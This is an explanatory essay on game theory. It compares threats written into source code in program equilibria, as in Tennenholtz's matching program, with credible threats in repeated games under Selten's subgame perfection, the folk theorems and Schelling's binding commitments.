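# Threats in source code as binding commitments, compared with credible threats in repeated games

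## Two games, and programs that read each other

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Threats are an important part of it. One player threatens to hurt another who does not cooperate, and the other has to judge whether the first would really do it. That usually depends on whether the first player would benefit later from carrying out the threat. A shopkeeper who expects to buy from the same supplier for years, for example, has a reason to punish a bad delivery, because the punishment will affect later deliveries. Since the 1980s a few economists and computer scientists have studied a different kind of threat, which a person writes into a computer program that other programs can read before anyone acts. Two small games show how such a program can make cooperation worthwhile for two selfish parties who meet only once.

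### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The first game takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police hold in separate cells. In Osborne's (2002) version, in *Nash Equilibrium*, each suspect spends one year in prison for a minor offence if both stay quiet. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three years. Staying quiet counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, not with the police), and informing counts as defecting.

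The table uses the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) call traditional in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*: 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. Any other payoffs ranked in the same order make the same game.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
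| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen. A *best response* is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best response either way, which makes it a *dominant action*, one that does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. The same is true for Column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two "rational" players therefore end up with less than two "irrational" ones could have had.

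A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which nobody can do better by changing their own action alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. If both players cooperate, either one gains by switching to defection (5 instead of 3), and if only one cooperates, that player gains by switching (1 instead of 0).

A player's *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player if the player responds as well as possible, so it limits how severely they can punish the player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's minmax payoff is 1, because when Column defects, Row does best to defect too and gets 1. Column cannot push Row lower by choosing at random. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row can defect and earn 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q on average, which is smallest when q is zero.

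### Chicken

In the second game, two drivers head straight for each other on a narrow road. The first to swerve loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. The entry *Game of Chicken* in GameTheory.net's dictionary (2006) gives the general order of a driver's payoffs, from best to worst: driving on while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing. The numbers 4, 3, 1 and 0 fit that order.

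| | Column yields | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The best response now depends on what the other driver does, so neither action is dominant. Driving on is better if the other driver yields (4 instead of 3), and yielding is better if the other drives on (1 instead of 0). The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither driver randomizes, and in each of them one driver yields while the other drives on. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields.

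In a third equilibrium, each driver randomises, yielding half the time. Against such a driver, yielding earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average and driving on earns (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so neither choice is better. Both drivers yielding is not an equilibrium, although it has the highest total payoff.

The minmax payoff in Chicken is 1, because the harshest thing one driver can do is drive on, and the other can then yield and get 1 rather than crash and get 0. Randomising would only soften the punishment here too, because yielding to a driver who yields with probability q earns 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is never below 1.

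So each game has an outcome that is worth 3 to both players but is not an equilibrium, and a player who responds sensibly can always secure at least 1. A threat can therefore lower that player's payoff from 3 to 1, but no further.

### The program game

In a *program game*, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also call an open-source game, each player submits a computer program instead of an action. The program reads the other player's program and then chooses the action. The *owner* is the person or agent who chooses a program and receives its payoff. The *executor* is whatever runs the submitted programs and turns their outputs into actions.

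Each of the two owners chooses a program without seeing the other's choice. The executor gives each program the text of the other as input and runs both. Each program returns an action, and the owners receive the payoffs from the table for that pair of actions. The choosing therefore happens at two levels. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, distinguish the original game between the programs from a higher game between the people who design them.

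A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching programs alone. It is a Nash equilibrium, only of the higher game. For two owners with programs p₁ and p₂, the condition on the first owner is

u₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ u₁(q, p₂) for every program q that the first owner could have submitted,

where u₁ is the first owner's payoff once both programs have run. The second owner has to meet the same condition.

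This definition also needs a rule for programs that run forever or output something that isn't an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) allows only programs without loops, which always finish, and assigns a very bad payoff to submitting a faulty one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) either requires programs to finish or treats a program that never finishes as having chosen a default action, such as defection. Any of these rules will do for what follows.

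The program at the centre of the subject is very short. The *matching program* for the Prisoner's Dilemma is:

> If the other program's text equals this program's text, cooperate; otherwise defect.

The part after "otherwise" is its *punishment branch*, the part that runs when the other program is not the expected one. Tennenholtz's proof that two matching programs form a program equilibrium fits in four lines:

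1. If both owners submit the matching program, the texts are equal, both programs cooperate, and each owner earns 3.
2. If one owner submits any other program instead, the texts differ, and the remaining matching program defects.
3. Against defection the new program earns 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so its owner gets at most 1.
4. Since 1 is less than 3, neither owner gains by switching.

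The same construction works for Chicken. The program yields if the two texts are equal and drives on otherwise. If both players submit it, both yield and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program faces an opponent that drives on, so that player can get at most 1. Tennenholtz extends the method to other games and other payoffs.

Defecting still gives a higher payoff than cooperating against any fixed action of the other player. But here the other player's action depends on the owner's choice of program. If the owner replaces the matching program with one that always defects, the other program reads the replacement and defects too. The owner therefore gets 3 by keeping the matching program and 1 by replacing it. Getting 5 would require the other program to cooperate while the owner's program defects, which this replacement cannot achieve.

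The matching program compares only texts, not behaviour, so an owner who submits a program that cooperates with everybody gets 0 against it. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, observes that adding a few spaces to a line produces a new type of program, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. The matching program is therefore not dominant in the program game, because the best reply to an opponent that cooperates only with copies of a slightly different text is that different text. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against a program that always defects. The four lines show that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium, but not that two owners who have never spoken will submit the same text. Oesterheld calls the arrangement brittle for this reason, and several programs now exist that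 cooperate with a wider range of partners.

### How a program can recognise its own text

Comparing the programs' texts avoids a problem that arises when each program runs the other to see what it will do and respond accordingly. Howard points out that each would have to finish simulating the other before it could act, so neither ever would. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, makes a similar point about rules of conduct. The rule "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", where C is cooperation, is not an algorithm. When both players follow it, it does not determine a single action, because both cooperating and both defecting would satisfy it. The rule "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me" does not have this defect.

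A smaller puzzle is how a program can recognise a copy of itself. Tennenholtz lets a program call up its own text as a file. If a program receives only the other's text, it would seem to need its own whole text stored inside it, but a text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything more.

Howard gets round this by writing the program in two halves: a list of instructions, then the same list in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program's text begins with the quoted passage, and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only an exact copy passes both checks. Howard's working version, in the programming language BASIC, has 37 lines: 18 of instructions, the same 18 again as data, and one to mark the end. An ordinary computer can therefore run the matching program, even under the stricter assumption.

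### Where the idea came from

Howard's program came from an older argument for cooperating. In 1966, Anatol Rapoport suggested that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Howard found this "clearly an unusual argument" and wanted a version that avoided its murkier questions about free will and causation. The economist Ken Binmore had proposed studying players with a complete numerical code for their way of thinking written on their foreheads. Howard turned that into an imaginary tournament between programs, in which a program could check whether its opponent was similar to itself.

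In Howard's example, five programs that always defect and five copies of the matching program each play every other program once. With the payoffs used here, each defector scores 9 points. Each matching program scores 17, with 12 from games against its copies and 5 from games against the defectors.

As the paper went to print, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Rubinstein presented it again in 1998 as an equilibrium of a "machine game". In 2004, Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium" and gave it a practical setting, in which software acts for its users on a shared computer and decides, for instance, whether to open their private disk space to public use. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions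 and a file that other programs can read.

### The missing reason to punish

All of this depends on the punishment branch, which deters an owner from switching programs because the other program would respond by defecting. Owners do not see each other's programs before submitting, so each is deterred by the program they expect the other to have submitted. In a Nash equilibrium, those expectations are correct.

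In a repeated game, theorists would also require that the punisher want to carry out the threat when the time comes, which is the idea behind subgame-perfect equilibrium. They would usually look for the motive in the rounds still to be played. Here the programs run only once, so a punishment can neither teach the other side a lesson nor protect a reputation. In Chicken, punishing can even leave the punisher worse off. If the other program drives on, the punishment branch drives on too, and its owner gets 0 instead of the 1 that yielding would have brought. The four-line proof is still correct, because none of its steps requires the punisher to have a reason to punish.

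## Threats the punisher will later want to carry out

In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten turned the requirement that a punisher must want to carry out a threat into a formal test. An example with two firms shows how the test works.

### A price war that nobody would fight

An incumbent firm has a market to itself and has warned that it will start a price war if a newcomer enters. Rasmusen (2005) gives numbers for this case in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*. The market brings in 300 at the monopoly price. If the two firms share it, competition reduces the total to 100, which they split evenly, and a price war reduces it to nothing. Entering costs the newcomer 10. The newcomer moves first, and the incumbent has a choice only if the newcomer enters. Each cell of the table lists the newcomer's payoff first.

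| | Incumbent shares | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer enters** | 40, 50 | −10, 0 |
| **Newcomer stays out** | 0, 300 | 0, 300 |

Two pairs of plans are Nash equilibria. In one, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares. In the other, the newcomer stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Here the newcomer cannot gain by entering, since it would get −10 instead of 0. The incumbent cannot gain by planning to share, since it gets 300 under either plan if the newcomer stays out.

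But if the newcomer enters anyway, the incumbent gets 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it will share. A newcomer who can work this out will ignore the warning. Chicago School economists such as McGee made the same objection in the 1950s, arguing that a price war would hurt the incumbent more than coming to terms with the newcomer. Rasmusen notes that the warning would work if the incumbent could bind itself in advance to fight. The newcomer would then stay out, and the incumbent would never have to fight.

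### Subgames and Selten's test

A *subgame* is a part of a game that can stand as a game of its own. It begins at a point where every player knows everything that has happened so far, and it includes everything that can follow. The whole game is also a subgame. The entry game has only one other subgame, which begins after the newcomer enters and consists of the incumbent's choice between sharing and fighting.

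Here, a strategy is a complete plan that covers every situation a player could face. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those play never reaches. The incumbent's plan to fight fails this test because, once the newcomer has entered, the incumbent does better by sharing. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares. A *credible threat* is one that its maker would choose to carry out if the occasion arose, so the incumbent's threat is not credible. When Selten received the economics prize in 1994, Mäler credited him in *Award ceremony speech* with excluding "empty" threats and promises of this kind.

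The difficulty was known before Selten. In the 1994 Nobel seminar on John Nash's work, Eric van Damme pointed to a passage on bargaining in which Nash says of a player A that "to execute the threat will not be something A would want to do". Nash dealt with this by assuming an umpire who compels A to carry out the threat. Selten asked which threats would be credible without an umpire.

The test depends on who moves when and who knows what, which a table of payoffs does not show. Selten stressed this in a 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, which also introduced the name "subgame perfect". Selten had earlier just said "perfect", but now wanted that word for a stricter requirement that allows for small mistakes. The incumbent's plan to fight is harmless to it only if newcomers are certain to stay out. If they enter by mistake once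 in a hundred times, the incumbent loses 50 each time they do, or 0.5 on average.

### How repetition supplies a motive

Now suppose the incumbent has branches in an endless series of towns, with a different newcomer in each, and every newcomer sees what happened in the earlier towns. Newcomers stay out as long as the incumbent has never shared a market. Once it has shared one, all later newcomers enter and it shares with all of them. If the first newcomer enters anyway, the incumbent can fight, earning nothing in that town and 300 in every later one, or share, earning 50 in every town.

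Which is better depends on how much the later towns count. The *discount factor*, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A payoff of 1 in the round after that has a value of d², and so on. A low d can mean that a player is impatient, or that the game will probably stop before the next round. A payoff of x in every round, starting now, has the value

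x + dx + d²x + … = x/(1 − d).

Fighting is therefore worth 300d/(1 − d) and sharing is worth 50/(1 − d). The incumbent prefers to fight if 300d is at least 50, so d must be at least 1/6. The price war costs as much as before, but it now raises the incumbent's later profits.

A chain store's threat to fight newcomers would lose its credibility if there were a fixed last town. Selten's original 1978 story has a chain with branches in exactly 20 towns. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) analyses a version in which the chain earns 5 in a town that nobody enters, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it fights. Fighting looks sensible, because if the chain fought the first seven newcomers and this deterred the next nine, it would already have 45, against 40 for sharing in all 20 towns. But in the 20th town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it will share. Everybody knows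 that, so fighting in the 19th town cannot deter anyone either, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because the threat seemed plausible but the theory ruled it out. Later economists found that a small doubt about the chain's payoffs is enough to restore the threat, since fighting early on can then persuade newcomers that the chain prefers fighting to sharing.

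Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels in the same way when the players know the number of rounds, as *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains. Both players will defect in the last round whatever happens, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before it. The three cases below therefore have no known last round.

### Permanent defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a repeated game, a new subgame begins at the start of every round, after every possible history of play. With discounting, only single-round departures from a strategy need to be checked, because if none of them is profitable, no series of departures is either. A strategy is therefore subgame perfect if no player, in any situation, gains by departing from it for one round and then returning to it.

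Suppose that both players, with the same payoffs as before, cooperate until somebody defects, and that after that both defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

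The numerator is what a defector gains in the first round. The denominator is the drop from the payoff for defecting alone to the payoff under punishment, so a harsher punishment would lower the required d. No harsher punishment is possible here, because 1 is the minmax payoff, so no threat can sustain mutual cooperation in every round when d is below 1/2.

The threat also has to be credible. Once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, so cooperating would bring 0 instead of 1 in the current round and change nothing afterwards. *Repeated Games* gives the general argument. If the players follow a one-shot Nash equilibrium regardless of history, today's action cannot affect tomorrow's payoff, so each round reduces to the one-shot game and nobody wants to deviate. The punisher in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma therefore loses nothing by punishing, whatever the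 value of d.

Nash described this pair of strategies in the early 1950s, while commenting on an experiment in which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. According to van Damme's account in the Nobel Prize seminar, Nash conceded that constant defection is the only equilibrium over exactly 100 rounds, but argued that permanent retaliation is nearly an equilibrium in that game and exactly one if the game never ends. Nash also doubted that real players could reason backwards through so many rounds.

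*Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) gives a more practical example, a price cartel in which n identical firms charge the monopoly price until one undercuts it, and then all sell at cost. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market once instead of 1/n of it forever, so the cartel holds if the discount factor d is at least 1 − 1/n. That is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. Firms again lose nothing by punishing, because none can make a profit while another sells at cost.

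### Tit for tat

With permanent defection, one slip ends cooperation for good. *Tit for tat* looks like a gentler way to get the same result. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It is famous for its success in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

If both players use tit for tat, their next moves depend only on the last round, so there are four situations to check. For each, the table shows a player's payoffs from following tit for tat and from doing the opposite once before returning to tit for tat.

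| Last round | Tit for tat requires | Payoffs from following it | Payoffs after one departure | Following it pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | d ≥ 2/3 |
| Only the other player defected | Defect | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | d ≤ 2/3 |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | d ≥ 1/4 |
| Both defected | Defect | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | d ≤ 1/4 |

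The payoffs alternate because each player copies the other's last move, so a single defection passes back and forth between them. Getting 5 in every other round is worth 5/(1 − d²) if it starts now and 5d/(1 − d²) if it starts next round.

After mutual cooperation, continuing to cooperate is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5/(1 − d²). Since 1 − d² is (1 − d)(1 + d), this simplifies to 3(1 + d) ≥ 5, or d ≥ 2/3. After a defection by the other player alone, the player chooses between the same two streams of payoffs, but tit for tat now requires the other choice. Punishing is at least as good as forgiving only if 5 ≥ 3(1 + d), or d ≤ 2/3. A patient player would rather forgive, because forgiving once restores cooperation from that round on. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* makes the general point that the player has to be both patient enough to cooperate and impatient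 enough to punish.

Both conditions hold when d is exactly 2/3. But after mutual defection, continuing to defect is worthwhile only if 1/(1 − d) ≥ 5d/(1 − d²), which simplifies to 1 + d ≥ 5d, or d ≤ 1/4. At d = 2/3 a player would do better to cooperate once, getting 0 in that round and 5 in the next. No discount factor satisfies all four conditions, so with these payoffs tit for tat is never subgame perfect. It is still a Nash equilibrium whenever d is at least 2/3, because the only situation that then arises is the one in the top row.

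*A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) gives the exact conditions under which tit for tat is subgame perfect. They imply that the payoffs for defecting alone and for cooperating alone must have the same total as the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here the totals are 5 and 4, so tit for tat fails. If the payoff for defecting alone were 4 instead of 5, both totals would be 4, and tit for tat would be subgame perfect only at d = 1/3. Players would punish there only because they were indifferent between punishing and not punishing.

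Tit for tat is not the only strategy with this problem. Kalai and colleagues call a strategy *reactive* if it depends only on the other player's past actions. They proved that if even one player uses a reactive strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in the other player's discount factor is defection in every round. The result doesn't apply to permanent retaliation, because it starts after a defection by either player. If it started only after the other player's defection, a player who had just defected would be supposed to cooperate in the next round while the other player retaliated, and would not want to.

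### One collision in repeated Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes forever is just playing a dominant action. Chicken is a harder case because a driver who drives on as punishment may cause a crash.

Suppose the two drivers follow this rule:

1. Both yield, as long as neither has departed from the rule.
2. If either driver departs from it, both drive on in the next round and crash.
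3. If both do drive on in that round, they go back to yielding. If either of them yields instead, the crash round starts again.

A driver who keeps to the rule while both are yielding gets 3 in this round and 3 in the next. One who drives on gets 4 now and 0 in the next round. After that both paths pay 3 per round, so the comparison involves only two rounds:

3 + 3d ≥ 4, or d ≥ 1/3.

Now consider the crash round itself, from the side of the driver who did nothing wrong. This driver expects the other to drive on. Driving on too brings 0 now and 3 in the next round. Yielding brings 1 now, but it restarts the punishment, so the next round brings 0. Again the paths are the same afterwards, and punishing pays if

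0 + 3d ≥ 1 + 0, or d ≥ 1/3.

The offender faces the same choice and the same condition, so both drivers take part in the crash to get back to a payoff of 3. Without the restart, a driver could yield in the punishment round, get 1 instead of 0, and return to mutual yielding just as quickly, so neither driver would carry out the punishment at any discount factor.

One round of crashing is also as strong a deterrent as any threat in Chicken can be. Nobody can hold a driver below the minmax payoff of 1 per round, and even the prospect of getting 1 forever deters only if 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), which again gives d ≥ 1/3. The drivers could avoid the crash by agreeing that an offender will yield forever while the other drives on. That threat also works when d ≥ 1/3, and the punisher gets 4 per round. The crash is more instructive because it shows that a punisher can be willing to suffer if refusing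 to punish would leave the punisher worse off.

If all goes well, the crash never happens. Spiegler (2005), in *Testing threats in repeated games*, objects that subgame perfection lets players justify their beliefs by events that nobody ever observes. Spiegler proposes a different kind of equilibrium, in which players must test a threat before they let it guide their behaviour. In an example based on Chicken, the drivers take turns driving on for three rounds, find out that the other does retaliate, and yield to each other from the fourth round on. Testing lowers their payoffs, so they are not maximising them at first. Under subgame perfection they would skip the test and rely on their knowledge of each other's payoffs, which is a strong assumption about strangers.

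### The folk theorems

The results above are instances of more general theorems. In the 1950s many game theorists believed that patient players could sustain almost any outcome in a repeated game, and they called this the folk theorem because nobody could claim the idea. Robert Aumann published a precise version in 1959. In the theorem's usual form, a combination of average payoffs can come from a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players can produce it with outcomes of the one-shot game, alternating between them if necessary, and if it gives every player more than their minmax payoff. The players follow a plan that produces these payoffs until somebody deviates, and then the others hold the deviator to the minmax payoff forever.

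Subgame perfection, unlike Nash equilibrium, accounts for what punishers lose by carrying out a threat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that when players discount the future, subgame perfection can rule out a substantial share of the outcomes that Nash equilibrium allows.

James Friedman's 1971 theorem avoids the problem by using only threats that the punisher has no incentive to abandon. If a combination of payoffs gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game would, and the players are patient enough, then a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game produces it. After any deviation, the players switch to that one-shot equilibrium forever, as with permanent defection. In Chicken, the suitable equilibrium has each driver yielding half the time and getting 2 on average. Switching to it forever deters deviation if 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d), so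 d must be at least 1/2, whereas the threat of a single crash requires a d of only 1/3.

Friedman's theorem also leaves out some outcomes. Suppose Column drives on while Row yields in three rounds out of four, and both yield in the other. Row averages 1.5 and Column 3.75, ignoring discounting within the cycle. Both averages are above the minmax payoff of 1, but no one-shot equilibrium is worse than this cycle for both drivers, so Friedman's method provides no threat to sustain it.

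Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) closed this gap in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* by giving the punishers a reason to punish. They proved that, with two players, every feasible combination of payoffs above the minmax levels comes from some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor d is close enough to 1.

Earlier theorists had given punishers a reason to carry out their threats when players do not discount future payoffs at all. A player who fails to punish is punished in turn, as is anyone who fails to carry out that punishment, and so on without end. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this scheme can fail when players discount. In their example, a punisher loses 2 in every round while the victim, by responding well, gets 0. Making the punisher go through with it takes a longer punishment than the original, which takes a still longer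 one to enforce, and so on. But a longer punishment is not much worse for a player who cares little about distant rounds, so eventually no punishment is long enough to enforce the one before it.

In their solution for two players, the players hold each other to the minmax payoff at the same time for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original plan. If either player departs from the punishment, it restarts. The same punishment therefore deters both the original offence and the refusal to punish, and it never has to get longer. The single crash in Chicken is this construction with a punishment of one round.

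With three or more players, the players may not all be able to hold one another to the minmax payoff at once. Fudenberg and Maskin then reward the punishers: after the punishment, each gets slightly more per round than if they had been the offender. This works only if the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that a reward for one need not be a reward for all. In their example of a game where payoffs can't, three players each choose between two options, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 if not. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they get 0 as well, and any later reward for them rewards the offender equally. In this game no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are.

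Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, gave conditions under which requiring threats to be credible rules out no Nash equilibrium payoffs once the discount factor d passes some level below 1. Credibility is therefore often a mild requirement for patient players, though meeting it still depends on future play.

### When there is no next round

When the discount factor d is 0, nothing after the current round counts. The incumbent needed d to be at least 1/6 to fight, permanent defection needed 1/2 to deter, tit for tat needed 2/3 to keep players cooperating, and the crash needed 1/3. None of these conditions holds at d = 0. The folk theorems don't apply either, because they require a high enough d.

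However, cooperation at d = 0 fails for different reasons in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player is still willing to defect as a punishment, which is why d = 0 satisfies the upper limits on d in the tit-for-tat table. But the punishment arrives in a round that the offender does not care about, so the offender compares 3 for cooperating with 5 for defecting, and defects. In Chicken, the willingness to punish disappears too. A driver tempted to break the arrangement compares 3 for yielding with 4 for driving on, and drives on. A driver who is supposed to punish compares 0 for driving on with 1 for yielding, and yields. Owners who submit programs for a single game are in the same position as players at d = 0.

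## Why a program's punishment branch needs no later motive

An owner who plays Chicken only once has no reason to want a crash, because there is no later round that could benefit from it. The matching program still drives on because the owner can no longer control it. Long before anyone put such a threat into a program, economists were writing about threats that a player is compelled to carry out.

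### Threats that an umpire enforces

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, studied bargaining between two players who can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. Each player first chooses a threat without knowing the other's. The players then bargain, and if they fail to agree, both must carry out their threats. The solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get if both carried out their threats.

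In Chicken, suppose both drivers threaten to drive on, so each gets 0 without an agreement. They agree that both will yield, because that gives the larger product of gains, 3 × 3 = 9, compared with 4 × 1 = 4 if only one yields. If Row had threatened to yield instead, Column would get 4 without any agreement, which is the most Column can get, and Row would get 1. Each driver therefore does best to threaten to drive on, even though neither would want to carry out the threat and crash.

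This works only if the drivers cannot back out. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, quotes Nash's assumption of "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, also analysed a version of the game without commitment, and they needed additional assumptions to recover the original results. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, let the players decide whether to commit to a threat. With two players, Mao found an equilibrium in which both commit and then agree on Nash's solution, but an example with three players has no such equilibrium. Enforcement matters most when the game is played once. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider enforcement a much smaller problem in repeated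 games where players can sign contracts.

### Players who bind themselves

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asked what people can do without an umpire. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and hopes to get it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 by paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the buyer would rather not buy. A seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

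The bet gives the buyer a motive to hold out later, but other devices in the essay remove the later choice. A negotiator can send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. A driver can go too fast to stop. Then only the other driver can prevent the crash, provided that driver realises the first can't stop. A *binding commitment* is a choice made in advance that its maker can't change when the time comes. The matching program works like the agent with fixed instructions. It doesn't change its owner's payoffs, so a crash is still worth 0 and yielding is still worth 1.

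Schelling points out that a person who makes a mutually harmful threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the other side acts. The person can still have a good reason to be bound by it, because if the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes the same reasoning in nuclear deterrence, where states tried to make retaliation believable by stretching a "trip wire" across an enemy's path or by staking their national honour on retaliating.

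Schelling observed that such a commitment works only if the other side knows about it. Some trucks, for example, carried signs saying that the driver couldn't control the alarm or locks, because a robber who didn't know this might still threaten the driver. In a program game, the other program reads the source code, so this condition is met.

A threat should also leave as little room for judgement as possible. Once it has failed to deter, both sides would like to find a loophole, and the threatened side can foresee that. The matching program leaves no room for judgement because it only checks whether two texts are identical.

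Schelling also warns that two commitments can collide. If two bargainers each sign a binding offer before the other's arrives by post, and the offers are incompatible, neither can give way and there is no sale. Likewise, two owners who both submit programs that always drive on will crash. Schelling adds that in some games a commitment to one fixed action can't deter anybody, so the player must commit to a *conditional* choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game. A program that always defects gives the other owner no reason to cooperate, whereas the matching program makes its cooperation depend on the other program.

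### Four premises

For a program's punishment branch to deter without any later motive, four things have to be true:

1. Each owner fixes a program before the other program reads it, and cannot change it afterwards.
2. The text that the other program reads is the text that the executor runs.
3. The program's output becomes the owner's action without the owner's consent.
4. Any change in what a program does shows in its text.

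Suppose the owner of a matching program in Chicken learns that the other driver will not yield. If the owner could still rewrite the program or reject its output, they would do so and yield. The program's text therefore has to be final, and its output has to take effect automatically.

The remaining danger is that the punishment branch doesn't run when it should. If the executor could run a different text from the one on display, an owner in the Prisoner's Dilemma could display the matching program and defect while the other program cooperates. An owner could do the same if the program could act differently without any change in its text, as it can when it consults a clock or an outside file. A program that uses only the two texts can't do this, because the same instructions with the same inputs give the same output, or the same probabilities if the program randomises.

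*Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) describes "DO", the command that ends each of these programs, as a commitment to an action. But Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not be the authority that carries out the actions they select. In that case, somebody has to make sure that the actions follow, however fast and accurate the computer is.

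The list doesn't include patience, reputation or what the owners will want once the programs have run. These make a threat credible in a repeated game.

### Where the owners' decisions fall

Subgame perfection is a condition on players' decisions, so whether a program meets it depends on when the owners can decide. Three versions of Chicken that differ only in timing illustrate this.

Row and Column each submit a program without seeing the other's. The executor then runs both programs, and the resulting actions determine the payoffs. Another subgame would have to start at a later decision by one of the owners, and there are no later decisions. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every program equilibrium is automatically subgame perfect. Selten's test still applies to the matching program, which passes it. But passing does little to recommend the program, because every other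 Nash equilibrium of this game passes too, including the bad ones.

An owner has no further choice after submitting a program. In the entry game, the incumbent can still choose between sharing the market and fighting once the newcomer has entered, whatever it had planned. Its empty threat of a price war would also pass if one drew the game as a single table in which both firms choose complete plans at once, but that table would leave out the incumbent's later decision. The difference between the two threats therefore comes from who can still act, not from how one draws the game.

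If Column reads Row's program before choosing, each program Row might submit begins a subgame in which only Column has a decision. Subgame perfection requires Column to choose a best response to each program. If Row has submitted the matching program, Column gets 3 by copying it and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so Column copies it. Column still takes Row's punishment branch as given, like the payoffs in the table, because Row has no decision left to make.

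In this version, Column's own threats are credible only if Column would later have a motive to carry them out. Column might threaten to crash unless Row submits the matching program. But if Row submits a program that always drives on, Column gets 0 by driving on and 1 by yielding, so Column will yield and Row will get 4. That is more than the 3 Row would get with matching programs, so Row has no reason to submit the matching program here, although a pair of matching programs is an equilibrium when both owners submit at the same time.

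In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that always defects would not help Row, because Column would defect too. If Row's program has to choose an action outright, Row can't get more than 3. To get more, Row would need Column to cooperate for a payoff of 0, but Column can always get at least 1 by defecting.

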